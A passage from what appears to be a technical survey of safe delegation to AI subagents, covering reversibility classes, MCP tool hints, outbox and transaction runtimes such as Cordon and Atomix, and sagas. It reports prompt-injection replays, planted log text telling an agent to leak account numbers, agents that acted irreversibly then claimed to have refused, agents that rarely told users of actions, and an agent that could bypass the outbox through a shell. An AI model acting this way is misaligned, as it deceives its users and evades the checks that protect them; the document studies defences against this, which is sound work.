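Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks from existing benchmarks. For each one, they wrote a task for a second agent that would conflict with it. They ran every pair ten times under each method with DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model. A run counted as correct if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. The table gives the times for the canary example and the average speed over all ten pairs.

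| Method | Canary example | Correct there? | Average speed compared with serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 |

In the canary example, CoAgent notified the release agent as soon as the repair agent fixed geo. The release agent changed the canary's image, kept the rest of its work, and finished the correction in 6.4 seconds. Under optimistic control, the release agent started over and needed about 29 seconds.

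Across all pairs, running without coordination gave a correct result in only 13% of trials. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Optimistic control caused 0.95 restarts per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as serial execution, compared with 1.15 times for CoAgent. In five of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, but did not test this.

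The tests ran only two agents at a time, and every pair was designed to conflict. Locks and restarts would cause less trouble for subagents that rarely use the same resources, so the gap between the methods would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

Declaring every tool's effects is also a lot of work, so CoAgent includes a separate agent that builds tools on request and has read-only access to the target system. Over 71 cluster tasks it built 25 tools, including 12 that write, all with a working undo. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an ordinary shell, and took 20% less time. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the tool list, which gave the agents ideas about what to check. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for well-chosen tools than for CoAgent's handling of conflicts.

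### Isolation or one child at a time

Running subagents one after another needs no merging or conflict protocol, and in tests by Lyu and colleagues it used the fewest tokens and was correct most often. Parallel work has to save enough time to justify the extra tokens and risk. CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as running the subagents in sequence, so a 100-minute job would take about 71 minutes. That may be worth 15% more tokens and a 5% chance of a wrong result when the result is easy to check and fix, but it isn't for a database that holds customers' payments.

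Running parts of the billing migration in parallel would save little time. If A takes ten minutes, B an hour and C half an hour, running them in sequence takes 100 minutes. C must wait for the other two, so overlapping A and B saves at most ten minutes. The parent can keep most of that saving and avoid a conflict over `billing.yaml` by changing the log setting before it starts either child, then allowing only B to edit the file.

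## Deciding in advance which actions can be undone

Running subagents in sequence keeps their changes separate, but a subagent can still delete the wrong table. The harm depends largely on whether someone can restore it. If the harness can check before each call whether an action is reversible, it can let the subagent act alone when a mistake could be repaired and ask a person when it couldn't. This requires a list of actions sorted by how well someone can undo them, which is hard to get right.

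### Permission is a separate question

C's scope lets it email 300 customers, although nobody can recall an email. The harness might also forbid A to edit a file that can be restored in a second. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) therefore check reversibility separately from permission. They also distinguish it from severity, because a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. If B takes the billing service offline, one command may bring it back, but customers can't pay in the meantime.

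*Always-On Agents* points out that common agent benchmarks count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, whether or not the agent recorded a way to reverse it.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

1. Someone saved the earlier state in full, before the action or in a version history.
2. The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
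3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose B changes the database address in `billing.yaml`. B can undo the change if the harness saved the old file, B can write to it, and the service hasn't loaded the new address yet. Once customers pay through the new database, restoring the old file no longer returns the system to its earlier state. An audit log alone may not be enough to undo the change, since it can record the old address without giving B permission to restore it.

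### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five Reversibility Classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing the saved state back, under the three conditions | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
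| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone |

R3 also includes any change to access rights, passwords or the availability of a service. The actions in the billing migration would fall into these classes:

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reads the logs | R0 | It changes nothing |
| B edits a saved copy of `billing.yaml` | R1 | B can write the old file back |
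| B creates a table in the new database | R2 | Deleting the table can leave a trace |
| C issues a €20 credit | R2 or R3 | R2 only if C can reverse it at a known cost |
| B switches the live service over | R3 | It affects availability |
| B deletes the old database | R3 or R4 | R3 only if an administrator holds a backup |
| C emails a customer | R4 | An outsider receives the content |

The payment provider may also notify the customer of a credit. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental notices when they classify an action, but they assign R4 to any intended message to an outsider. They admit that the boundary between the two needs clearer guidance.

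C's €6,000 limit already works as the pre-approved budget for R2. The emails need explicit approval, but the company could approve the list and the text once instead of answering 300 requests.

### How the classifier rates a call

Each tool's record gives it a base class for its broadest effect. Rules about the arguments can lower the class for narrower uses, and the first matching rule applies. For example, if a tool changes how long a service keeps logs, extending the period is easy to reverse, but shortening it may make the service permanently delete old logs.

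A rule should recognise a specific safe form, because one that only checks for dangerous words can miss a hidden write, as the SQL hook in Claude Code can. If a tool has no record or trusted description, the classifier rates it R4. The released software prompts a person about actions rated R2 to R4 and leaves those rated R0 or R1 to the agent's existing permissions.

The company can lower an action's class by saving the earlier state first. It must declare what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps the copy. The harness must confirm that the copy exists before the call, or the original class applies. *Parallax* (2026) similarly describes a runtime that takes a snapshot before every action it classifies as destructive or irreversible. Snapshots help with B's files but not with C's emails. For irreversible external actions, *Parallax* recommends human approval.

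The harness should also send the notice that R1 requires. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents acted more readily when the action was reversible. In one test with a reversible action, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs where they acted.

### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

MCP already lets a server describe its tools with four yes-or-no hints. As the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains, a client makes a cautious assumption when a hint is missing:

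| Hint | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|
| The tool only reads | No |
| Its changes may be destructive | Yes |
| Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | No |
| It deals with outside systems | Yes |

Many servers omit the hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these assumptions. A server can also mark a tool as read-only when the tool actually deletes files, so clients must not rely on hints from servers they don't trust. The blog recommends using hints to decide when to ask for confirmation, and using sandboxes or network controls where the company needs a guarantee.

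The hints don't cover who could undo a change, at what cost, or by when, so Waghmare and Sufi converted them into classes as best they could. They assigned read-only tools to R0 and any other tools that interact with outside systems to R4. Of the remaining tools, they assigned destructive ones to R3 and the others to R1. No combination of hints leads to R2.

They compared the result with their own registry of tool records and found hints for 481 tools. The hints and the registry differed on 118 of these (24.5%), with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the harness would ask a person. If it followed the hints, the harness would not ask about 20 tools for which the registry requires it, including ten that the registry rates R4 and the servers mark read-only. It would ask about 41 others for which the registry does not require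 it. The registry is a draft, so a difference doesn't show which classification is wrong.

### How reliable the registry is

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and rates 333 of them R0. Of the other 203, it rates 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. If these labels are right, more than half the tools that change anything make irreversible changes, and a child agent could use only 15% of them without asking. These are counts of tools rather than uses, so they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

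Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance. To check it, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry. The ratings agreed with it well at the two ends of the scale and poorly in between.

| Registry class | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
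| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The R1 row is the most worrying because R1 is the only class that lets an agent change something without asking. The review confirmed the class of one of the 31 tools. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about whether outsiders see a change and who can reverse it, and a tool's name doesn't show either.

This was a weak test of the registry. Sufi is a coauthor, and he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. At least one proposal was wrong because the AI missed that a search tool could also write a file. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, the ones most open to dispute. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match rate from 51% to about 74%.

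The classifier also passed all 738 checks of its rules. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from those same rules, so this shows that the classifier follows the rules, not that the rules are correct.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi next applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from AgentDojo and a customer-service benchmark. Without rerunning the agent, they counted the calls at which each policy would have required it to ask a person. Under one policy, a simple read/write rule, the agent must ask before any call that changes something.

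Their own policy adds a session guard. After an agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the company has approved the destination. Fetching a web page counts because its address can contain private information. If a customer planted text in the logs telling A to open a web address containing account numbers, the guard would stop A and request approval.

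| Policy | Attack actions stopped for approval | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The guard caught 11 more attacks with nine more requests, but all 11 catches depend on treating web pages as a way for data to leave. When Waghmare and Sufi treated them as ordinary reads, the number caught fell back to 18. The evidence therefore supports watching what read-only tools send out more than it supports the five classes. The comparison also leaves out 18 of the 47 runs in which attacks succeeded, because no single action could be identified as the attack.

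The classes also didn't reduce the number of requests, though Waghmare and Sufi had hoped they would. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Since people accept most requests and stop reading them closely, some of the 29 attacks might well have gone through anyway.

### When an undo destroys or misses something

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing an action works. In the file tests, they compared three ways to remove an agent's edit from a text, which a colleague had sometimes edited afterwards.

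| Situation | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nothing changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Works | Works | Works |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

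The same could happen in the billing migration. If a colleague changes the log setting after B edits `billing.yaml`, restoring B's snapshot erases the colleague's change. The three conditions don't prevent this, because the colleague is not an outsider. It would help to add a fourth condition that the undo must keep any legitimate work done since the action.

The Git tests included a command that removes the latest commit but keeps its changes in the files. It worked in the ordinary case. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the command restored the files but not Git's record of the unfinished merge. When a colleague had made a later commit, the command removed that commit from the branch instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. The registry rates committing as R1, which is correct only if the agent didn't commit during a merge and nobody has committed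 since.

In SQLite, a small database system, deleting a newly created table usually restored the earlier state. If the table numbered its rows automatically, the deletion left behind an empty internal table, which is probably harmless and which R2 allows. Deleting a table after a colleague had added a row was worse. It erased the row but left the database looking exactly as it had at the start, so a check that only compares the starting and final states would pass.

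Even closing a browser tab was not always fully reversible. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. The tests were small and hand-picked, and nobody was writing during the undo, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often.

### Rating a whole task

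Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, reversible ones, compensable ones and irreversible ones. They count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi rate it R4 because the recipient may already have read the first message. The stricter rating suits C better, since 300 customers would still remember after a correction that the company had promised them money.

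Zhai and colleagues also rate a whole task, T, by its reversibility ratio:

ρ(T) = (tools that change nothing + tools with an exact undo) / all tools available

Child A only reads, so its ratio is 1. Child C has one tool for credits and one for emails, so its ratio is 0. Adding a tool that reads the account list would raise C's ratio to 1/3 without making its emails any easier to take back.

They infer that a run of n actions should include at least (1 − ρ)n that are costly or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with one reading tool and one email tool has ρ = 1/2, but it may read 99 pages and send one email. For delegation, the expected number of calls in each class would be more useful.

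They are right, more generally, that a better model can't remove the harm from an action that conflicts with what the user turns out to want. The company has to change the tools or postpone the action.

They tested this with simulated tools, changing the user's instructions just after the agent had done something that conflicted with the new ones. Their method finds the earliest conflicting action that cannot be undone exactly, compensates for it and everything after it, and keeps the work before it. With DeepSeek-V3, the method scored 3.07 out of 5 and discarded an average of 0.78 steps, compared with 3.17 and 11.41 for starting again.

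When every tool was reversible, the method scored 0.19 points less than an agent that knew the final instructions from the start. At lower ratios of reversible tools, the gap ranged from 0.44 points at a ratio of 0.25 to 0.77 points at 0.75. The ratio therefore distinguished fully reversible tasks from the others better than it ranked the others by the size of the gap.

### Searching for an undo before each call

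A fixed class can't take account of the current state, such as whether a booking is still open. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for a way back each time an agent proposes a change:

1. POLAR works out the current state from the database and the calls made so far.
2. It searches hand-written records for actions that would reverse the proposed one.
3. It gives each reversing action a score, φ, between 0 and 1.
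4. It blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80.

An exact reversal scores w, the record author's confidence in it. Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee. Actions that use something up for good or have an outside effect score 0. A sequence π scores as much as its weakest step u:

φ(π) = min φ(u)

Suppose the record for reversing a credit has w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.1. The score is 0.855, and C may issue the credit. If the loss is 0.2, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks the credit, while it always blocks the emails.

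Kang and colleagues tested six models on customer-service tasks in three fields. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and field. In airline bookings, it raised the scores of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately ask for, and the score of one of the stronger models fell by 0.24.

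The search may not explain the gains. In one test, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact reversals, and the airline records contain none. POLAR then blocked nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Blocking a weak model's changes may be enough to improve its score on these tasks. POLAR also never carries out the reversing sequences, so nobody knows how many would work.

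### Using classes to decide what to delegate

An action's class depends on the particular installation, so the tool's name is not enough to assign it. The company can rely on "B can restore this file" if it has tested this with B's own permissions, on a copy that somebody else has since edited. Without such a test, the higher class is the safer choice. R0 and R4 look dependable enough to use as a first filter, but R1 needs testing in each installation.

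The agent shouldn't decide for itself which of its actions can be undone. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused. A check in the harness seems to help. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damaged correct work after someone falsely accused them of a mistake. When the harness blocked rollbacks and deletions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again, this overcorrection fell by about 72%. A written instruction to present evidence first reduced it by about 69%, but an agent can ignore an instruction.

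Before delegating, the parent can look up the class of every call a subtask needs and divide the work according to the highest one. A can run unattended. B can prepare the new database alone, but the switch-over should wait for a person. Deleting the old database should not be part of B's task, because the migration works without it and the old database is the best means of undoing the migration. C should start last, after someone has approved the list and the text of the emails.

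The parent also has to consider how a child's output will be used. All of A's calls are R0, but its list determines who receives C's credits and emails. If A returns 3,000 accounts by mistake, there is nothing to undo until C acts on the list. The parent should therefore have the list checked as carefully as the emails.

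## Holding external effects back until the task is checked

C can write its emails to a queue so that someone can check them before they go out. The runtime can then send them once the whole billing job has passed its checks. Database engineers developed this approach decades before anyone built agents, for actions that a database can't undo, such as paying out cash.

### Real actions and the output commit problem

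*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a correct change of state that takes effect completely or not at all and survives failures. The system keeps a log that lets it undo or redo ordinary updates. A log can't reverse what Gray calls real actions, which affect the physical world, so the system postpones them until the transaction has committed. The device that carries out a real action also records it and ignores any command to repeat it. A cash machine that followed both rules would pay out only after the bank had recorded the withdrawal, and would not pay twice if the bank's computer restarted and repeated the command.

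Researchers who study crash recovery call a closely related difficulty the output commit problem. After a crash, a program can restart from a saved state, but it can't take back output it has already released. So before releasing any output, it must make sure that no later crash could return it to a state in which it never produced that output. It usually does this by saving a log or a checkpoint to disk.

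That makes an email recoverable but not necessarily correct. If C saved a list of 3,000 wrong accounts to disk and then emailed them all, it would have solved the output commit problem and still done the harm. With delegated work, the output also has to wait until someone or something has checked the task.

### Cordon's protocol

*Cordon* treats a whole delegated task, which may take many tool calls, as one "semantic transaction". The transaction goes through three phases:

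1. Prepare. The agent works as usual, but the runtime intercepts its tool calls. It makes file changes in a private copy and puts outgoing actions in a queue.
2. Validate. The runtime checks the file changes, the queued actions, the results behind them and the agent's permissions together.
3. Commit or abort. If the check succeeds, the runtime moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the approved actions. Otherwise, it discards the changes and cancels the actions.

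The condition for committing a transaction T is:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here E is the set of external effects, and W and D are the local writes and deletes. Cₜ combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time t. Cordon may commit only if T passes validation, its external effects are still waiting, and the runtime can still restore every local change. Because Cₜ is taken at the moment of commit, if the company lowers a limit while the emails are waiting, the lower limit applies to them.

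The formula does not define what makes a transaction valid. Cordon uses nine rules for this. For example, no secret may reach an unauthorised recipient, and a human approval covers only one object, action, recipient and period of time. The company would have to add its own rule limiting a list to 300 accounts, or Cordon could approve A's list of 3,000.

The private copy of the files is called shadow state. When B edits `billing.yaml`, B sees the change the next time it reads the file, while the running service still reads the old version. Before a shell command runs, Cordon copies the workspace into a temporary folder, adds the changes so far, and lets the command write only there, with network access off by default. After the command runs, Cordon checks which files changed, so it can catch writes that the command's text doesn't reveal. Copying takes longer for larger workspaces, so the snapshots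 leave out some folders, including the one where Git keeps its records.

Outgoing actions wait in the effect outbox. For each of C's emails, the outbox would record the recipient, the text, the earlier results it relies on, its approval status, an idempotency key, and whether it has been sent.

Cordon records those earlier results as lineage, a graph of which result led to which. *Cordon* gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage, reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and drafts a Slack message to colleagues. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key could miss a summary that reveals it in other words. Cordon follows the links from the log to the summary to the message, and blocks the message if the channel has no permission to receive secrets. In the billing migration, lineage could link each credit to the log entries that put its account on A's list,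 which would help a reviewer spot text planted by a customer.

Lineage is hard to track through a language model because anything in the model's context may have influenced what it writes. If the runtime records too few links, it misses leaks. If it assumes that every input influenced every later output, an agent that has read one secret will need approval for almost every message it sends afterwards.

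Before it commits, Cordon also saves a manifest of the staged changes and pending effects, so that it can recover from a crash:

| State at the crash | What Cordon does after restarting |
|---|---|
| It had prepared the task but has no record of running anything | Aborts |
| It had partly run the task's commands | Asks a person to review it |
| It was validating | Validates again |
| It had started to commit | Finishes if the files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
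| It may have sent an external effect | Sends it again only with evidence that the first attempt failed |

### B fails with 300 emails in the outbox

Suppose again that C's emails also announce the new billing system, and that B's migration fails. When C sent its emails directly, 120 customers received an incorrect message before the harness could stop it. With an outbox, the failure goes like this:

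1. C writes its 300 emails. The runtime stores each one and returns a note that it is in the queue.
2. B's migration fails, and the parent receives the error at the join point.
3. The runtime applies the company's rule that the emails may go out only if the migration succeeded.
4. The transaction aborts. The runtime cancels all 300 emails and discards B's edits to `billing.yaml`.

No customer receives anything. The runtime doesn't restore the new database, because Cordon's shadow state covers files and supported configuration, not a database on another machine. B's half-finished tables stay there until someone deletes them, but they do no harm as long as nobody has switched to the new database.

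This works only if B and C belong to the same transaction. Cordon starts a new transaction when the delegated authority changes. C has narrower permissions than its parent, so under a literal reading of that rule, C's emails would be in a separate transaction, which could commit before B fails.

But a transaction can also cover too much. The credits make up for a fault in the old system, and the company owes them whether or not the migration works. If they share a transaction with B, a failure in B needlessly delays €6,000 in compensation. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) recommends making each transaction the smallest unit of work whose effects must succeed or fail together. By that rule, the credits and the emails about them belong in one transaction, and the announcement of the new system belongs in another with B.

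C can also finish its work before any of its emails go out. It should therefore report to the parent that 300 emails are waiting, not that it has sent them. If C's one-hour permission expires in the meantime, a runtime that checks authority at commit should refuse to send them. The company can avoid this by renewing the permission when it approves the batch.

### When the next step needs the result

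Suppose each email must include the reference number of the customer's credit. The payment provider creates that number when it issues the credit, so C has no number to write while the credits are waiting in the outbox. The company could let C leave a placeholder, which the runtime fills in after releasing the credit. A placeholder works for a reference number, but not if C has to read the provider's response to decide what to do next.

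Atomix, Mohammadi and colleagues' runtime, avoids the problem when the company can reverse a credit. It carries out reversible actions immediately and returns the provider's real answer, but holds back irreversible ones such as emails. C would get the credit number and put it in an email, which Atomix would hold. If the transaction aborts, Atomix deletes the email and reverses the credit. The customer may already have seen the credit by then, which Mohammadi and colleagues accept because Atomix has to work with services that they can't modify.

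Some services let an agent learn the result of an action before committing to it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed before the agent finds that it has exceeded the budget. It can cancel the hotel but not the flight. If the airline and the hotel had offered quotes, the agent could have added up the prices before buying anything. If they had offered holds that expire automatically, it could have reserved both and let one lapse.

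Neither helps when the agent needs to see a real reaction. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent negotiating for its user, which can't learn the other side's answer without sending an offer. Agents that repair live systems have the same problem, so Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent runtime holds back only the writes it can't undo.

B reaches this point at the switch-over. It can rehearse the migration on a copy, but it can't see how the service behaves with real customers until they are using the new database. B can't observe that result while the switch-over is held in an outbox, so the company needs a tested way to switch back as well as a person's approval.

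### Releasing several effects together

Even after a successful check, the runtime can't release all 300 credits and 300 emails in a single step. It sends requests one after another to two services, and either may stop responding halfway through. Mohammadi and colleagues agree with Trofimov and Novikov that no runtime can fix this by itself. Each service would first have to guarantee that it can carry out its share, then wait for a common signal to do so. Ordinary mail servers and most web services don't offer this.

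Atomix retries a failed release a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects it released and which it did not. The order of release also matters. If the runtime sends each email only after the provider confirms that customer's credit, a failure can leave some customers with a credit and no explanation. Sending the emails first is worse, because a failure could leave customers expecting money that never arrives.

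### Changes that happen while an effect waits

The longer an effect waits, the more likely it is that the reason for it no longer holds. For example, while C's credits are in the outbox, someone in customer support might compensate one of the customers by hand. Releasing the credits would then pay that customer a second time.

The runtime could refuse to release a credit if the customer's record has changed since C read it, but records also change for harmless reasons. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to put a validated data snapshot into use. A routine audit update and a failed validation both give the snapshot a new version number, but only the failed validation makes the agent's action unsafe. A check on the version number alone blocks the action in both cases. For C, it would be better to check whether the customer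 has already received compensation for this fault.

That fact could change just after the check. The system in *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) keeps its local database locked until it has finished the checks and recorded the decision. Committing took 3.22 milliseconds on average. The database can save its own changes and the outbox entry in one step, but the remote action has to happen separately, so the system may deliver a request more than once. It relies on the receiver to ignore copies, much as Gray's devices do.

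### How Cordon performed

The Cordon paper tests its system on 45 workflows that each led to a risky effect, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent carried out the effect in all 45. The paper also builds simplified versions of existing defences, including prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters. These stopped 14 before commit, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon intercepted all 45.

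In one case, an agent followed a setup note and ran what looked like a routine helper command. The command would also have added data to a configuration file for SSH, a program for logging in to other machines. Cordon ran the command in shadow state, found the write and blocked it before it reached the real file.

The 45 out of 45 result is less impressive than it sounds because the same team built the workflows and the rival defences, and the workflows test the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover. The team tested only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An interception can also be just a request for approval, so a person who accepts every request may still let the risky effect through.

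The authors measured how long the same 45 workflows took with a user who approved every request, one who rejected every request, and a mixture of the two. The times include waiting for approval.

| | No protection | All approved | All rejected | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per workflow | 25.55 s | 31.35 s | 23.64 s | 31.12 s |
| Calls to the model | 162 | 119 | 125 | 127 |
| Tokens | 1.89 million | 1.36 million | 1.42 million | 1.45 million |
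| Approval requests | 0 | 45 | 36 | 40 |

Excluding the time spent waiting for approvals, Cordon was 24.6% to 27.9% faster than the unprotected agent. *Cordon* attributes the savings to stopping unsafe runs early, so they probably don't apply to harmless tasks. The figures also imply that each approval took only about 12 seconds when the user approved everything. A manager who has to read C's list could easily need several minutes.

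Cordon solved 90.0% of the harmless customer-service tasks, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected agent, and both solved all the harmless command-line tasks. Holding effects back doesn't seem to have made the agent less capable. However, these tests measured only task success, so they don't show how often Cordon would interrupt harmless work.

A separate test of rollback used five scripted failures, with 15 trials in total. Cordon restored the files in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Git's restore command took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 of 15 trials but did not restore changed file permissions. However, Cordon does much of its work before anything fails, and the whole sequence of failed step, rollback and check took 179 milliseconds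 with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git. That difference is small compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

### Holding back is not the same as checking

Atomix gives more direct evidence about outgoing messages. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which an email should not go out because the task had failed, timed out or otherwise become invalid. They ran another 500 in which the email should go out, and every method delivered all of those emails.

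| Method | Wrong emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Act first, compensate after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and repeat the work | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Two other methods that held emails back also sent none of the wrong ones, so the result supports waiting in general rather than Atomix in particular. Atomix's advantage is that connecting a tool takes about 17 lines of code, compared with 30 to 50 for the other two.

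In another test, Atomix committed all 22 emails or updates that were ready to commit but had invalid content. When the researchers added a content check before commit, it committed none. An outbox alone would therefore delay A's 3,000 wrong emails and then send them all, so the delay is useful only if something checks the list before they go out.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026) focus on that examination in *Agentic Transaction*. Their agent analyses data in short cycles of exploring, running code and validating the result. It keeps a cycle's changes only if they pass validation. Otherwise, it discards them and tries again, up to twice. One of the checks uses a small second model to measure how likely the agent's code is with and without the evidence from the exploration. If the evidence makes little difference, the agent probably didn't base the code on it, and the cycle fails.

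On 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%, both using Qwen3.5. The agent took more than twice as many steps and cost $0.10 per task, compared with $0.08 for Claude Code. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, its lead shrank to 3.2 points (77.4% against 74.2%), and it cost $0.61 per task, compared with $0.12. When Sun and colleagues let failed attempts remain in the workspace and the agent's memory, its score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. This is good evidence for keeping unchecked work away from later steps, but the tests measured the quality of answers, not whether the system can hold back a payment or an email.

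### Delay, approvals and ways around the outbox

The software adds almost no delay. Atomix takes 7.7 microseconds per step, and even Cordon's heavier checks take little time compared with a person's approval. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the rest of the task. C's emails can wait an hour for B without much harm, but the message to the engineers in Cordon's example can't. If the agent holds its outage report until it has finished the repair, the people who could help learn about the outage too late. The company should let such messages go out immediately, perhaps with a fixed text and recipient, and keep the outbox for messages that can wait.

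An outbox can make approval easier because all 300 emails are in one place before any are sent. A reviewer can compare the number of emails with the number of affected customers, read the template and check a few accounts closely. But a careless approval does more harm because it releases the whole batch, so the €6,000 limit should still apply after approval.

The runtime also has to know which actions to hold, and tools rarely provide that information in a standard form. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and found that only 12.9% had a usable label for whether their changes were destructive. No standard label indicates whether a tool offers a hold or a delayed release, so developers have to classify the tools by hand. In a separate test, Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified an effect, and 17 of 200 irreversible effects were not held back.

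An agent can also bypass the outbox. Atomix controls only the calls that go through its own connectors. Cordon rejects tools it can't interpret or records that they crossed its boundary, but a record can't undo a sent email. If C has a shell with network access and the password for the mail server, it can write a script that sends all 300 emails directly. It might do this only because the official tool seems slow. As with the payment provider's key, the company should keep the mail password from C, and give it only to the outbox. C should have no network access except to the outbox.

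## Rollback and compensating actions

Suppose the company has no outbox. C has credited and emailed 120 customers when someone notices that A searched the logs for the wrong week. The fault affected none of those customers. Stopping C saves the other €3,600, but the 120 customers still have €2,400 in credits and an email about them, so the company needs compensating actions, such as reversing the credits.

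### Checkpoints and logs

State that the runtime holds itself is much easier to recover. A checkpoint is a copy of that state at one moment. A log lists every change with the old and new values.

Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint of B's workspace at 10:00. B enters the new database address at 10:05 and a wrong port number at 10:10. The harness can recover in three ways:

- It can restore the checkpoint, which removes both changes.
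- It can read the log backwards and write back the old port number, which keeps the new address.
- It can restore the checkpoint and repeat the logged changes up to 10:05. This also keeps the address, and it works even if a crash has damaged the current files.

The harness has to write each log entry to disk before it makes the change. Otherwise, a crash could leave a change with no record of the old value. The same order applies to external effects. If the harness records a credit only after the provider confirms it, a crash can leave a credit that nobody knows to reverse. If it first writes an entry such as "about to credit account 1047", the company at least knows which account to check.

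Several agent products, including LangGraph, Cursor and Google's ADK, let users return an agent to an earlier checkpoint. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) points out that this restores the agent's local state but leaves outside services as they are. Google's documentation warns users about this limitation.

### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for database jobs that take too long to run as one transaction. A saga divides the job into steps, T₁ to Tₙ. Each step is a small transaction that commits immediately, and each has a compensating action, U₁ to Uₙ, that offsets it. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs:

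T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Uⱼ₋₁, …, U₁

As a program, a saga looks like this:

```
done = []
for step in steps:
    log("starting", step)
    result = run(step)
    if result is a success:
        log("finished", step, result)
        done.append(step)
    else:
        for old in reversed(done):
            compensate(old)
        report the failure and stop
```

The failed step needs no compensation, because a failed transaction leaves no changes. A request to a web service, however, may take effect even if the caller never receives a response. If C requests credit 121 and the request times out, the runtime has to check with the provider whether there is a credit to reverse.

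The compensations run in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If B creates a database and then points a service at it, the runtime should point the service back before it deletes the database.

Ordinary transactions offer four guarantees, known by the initials ACID. A saga keeps only some of them.

| Guarantee | Ordinary transaction | Saga |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | The whole job happens or none of it does | Holds for each step, but not for the whole job |
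| Consistency | The data obey the company's rules afterwards | Holds at the end only if the compensations are correct |
| Isolation | Other programs don't see unfinished work | Other programs see each step as soon as it commits |
| Durability | Committed changes survive a crash | The same, for each step |

For C, the loss of isolation matters most, because a customer can spend a credit before the saga reverses it.

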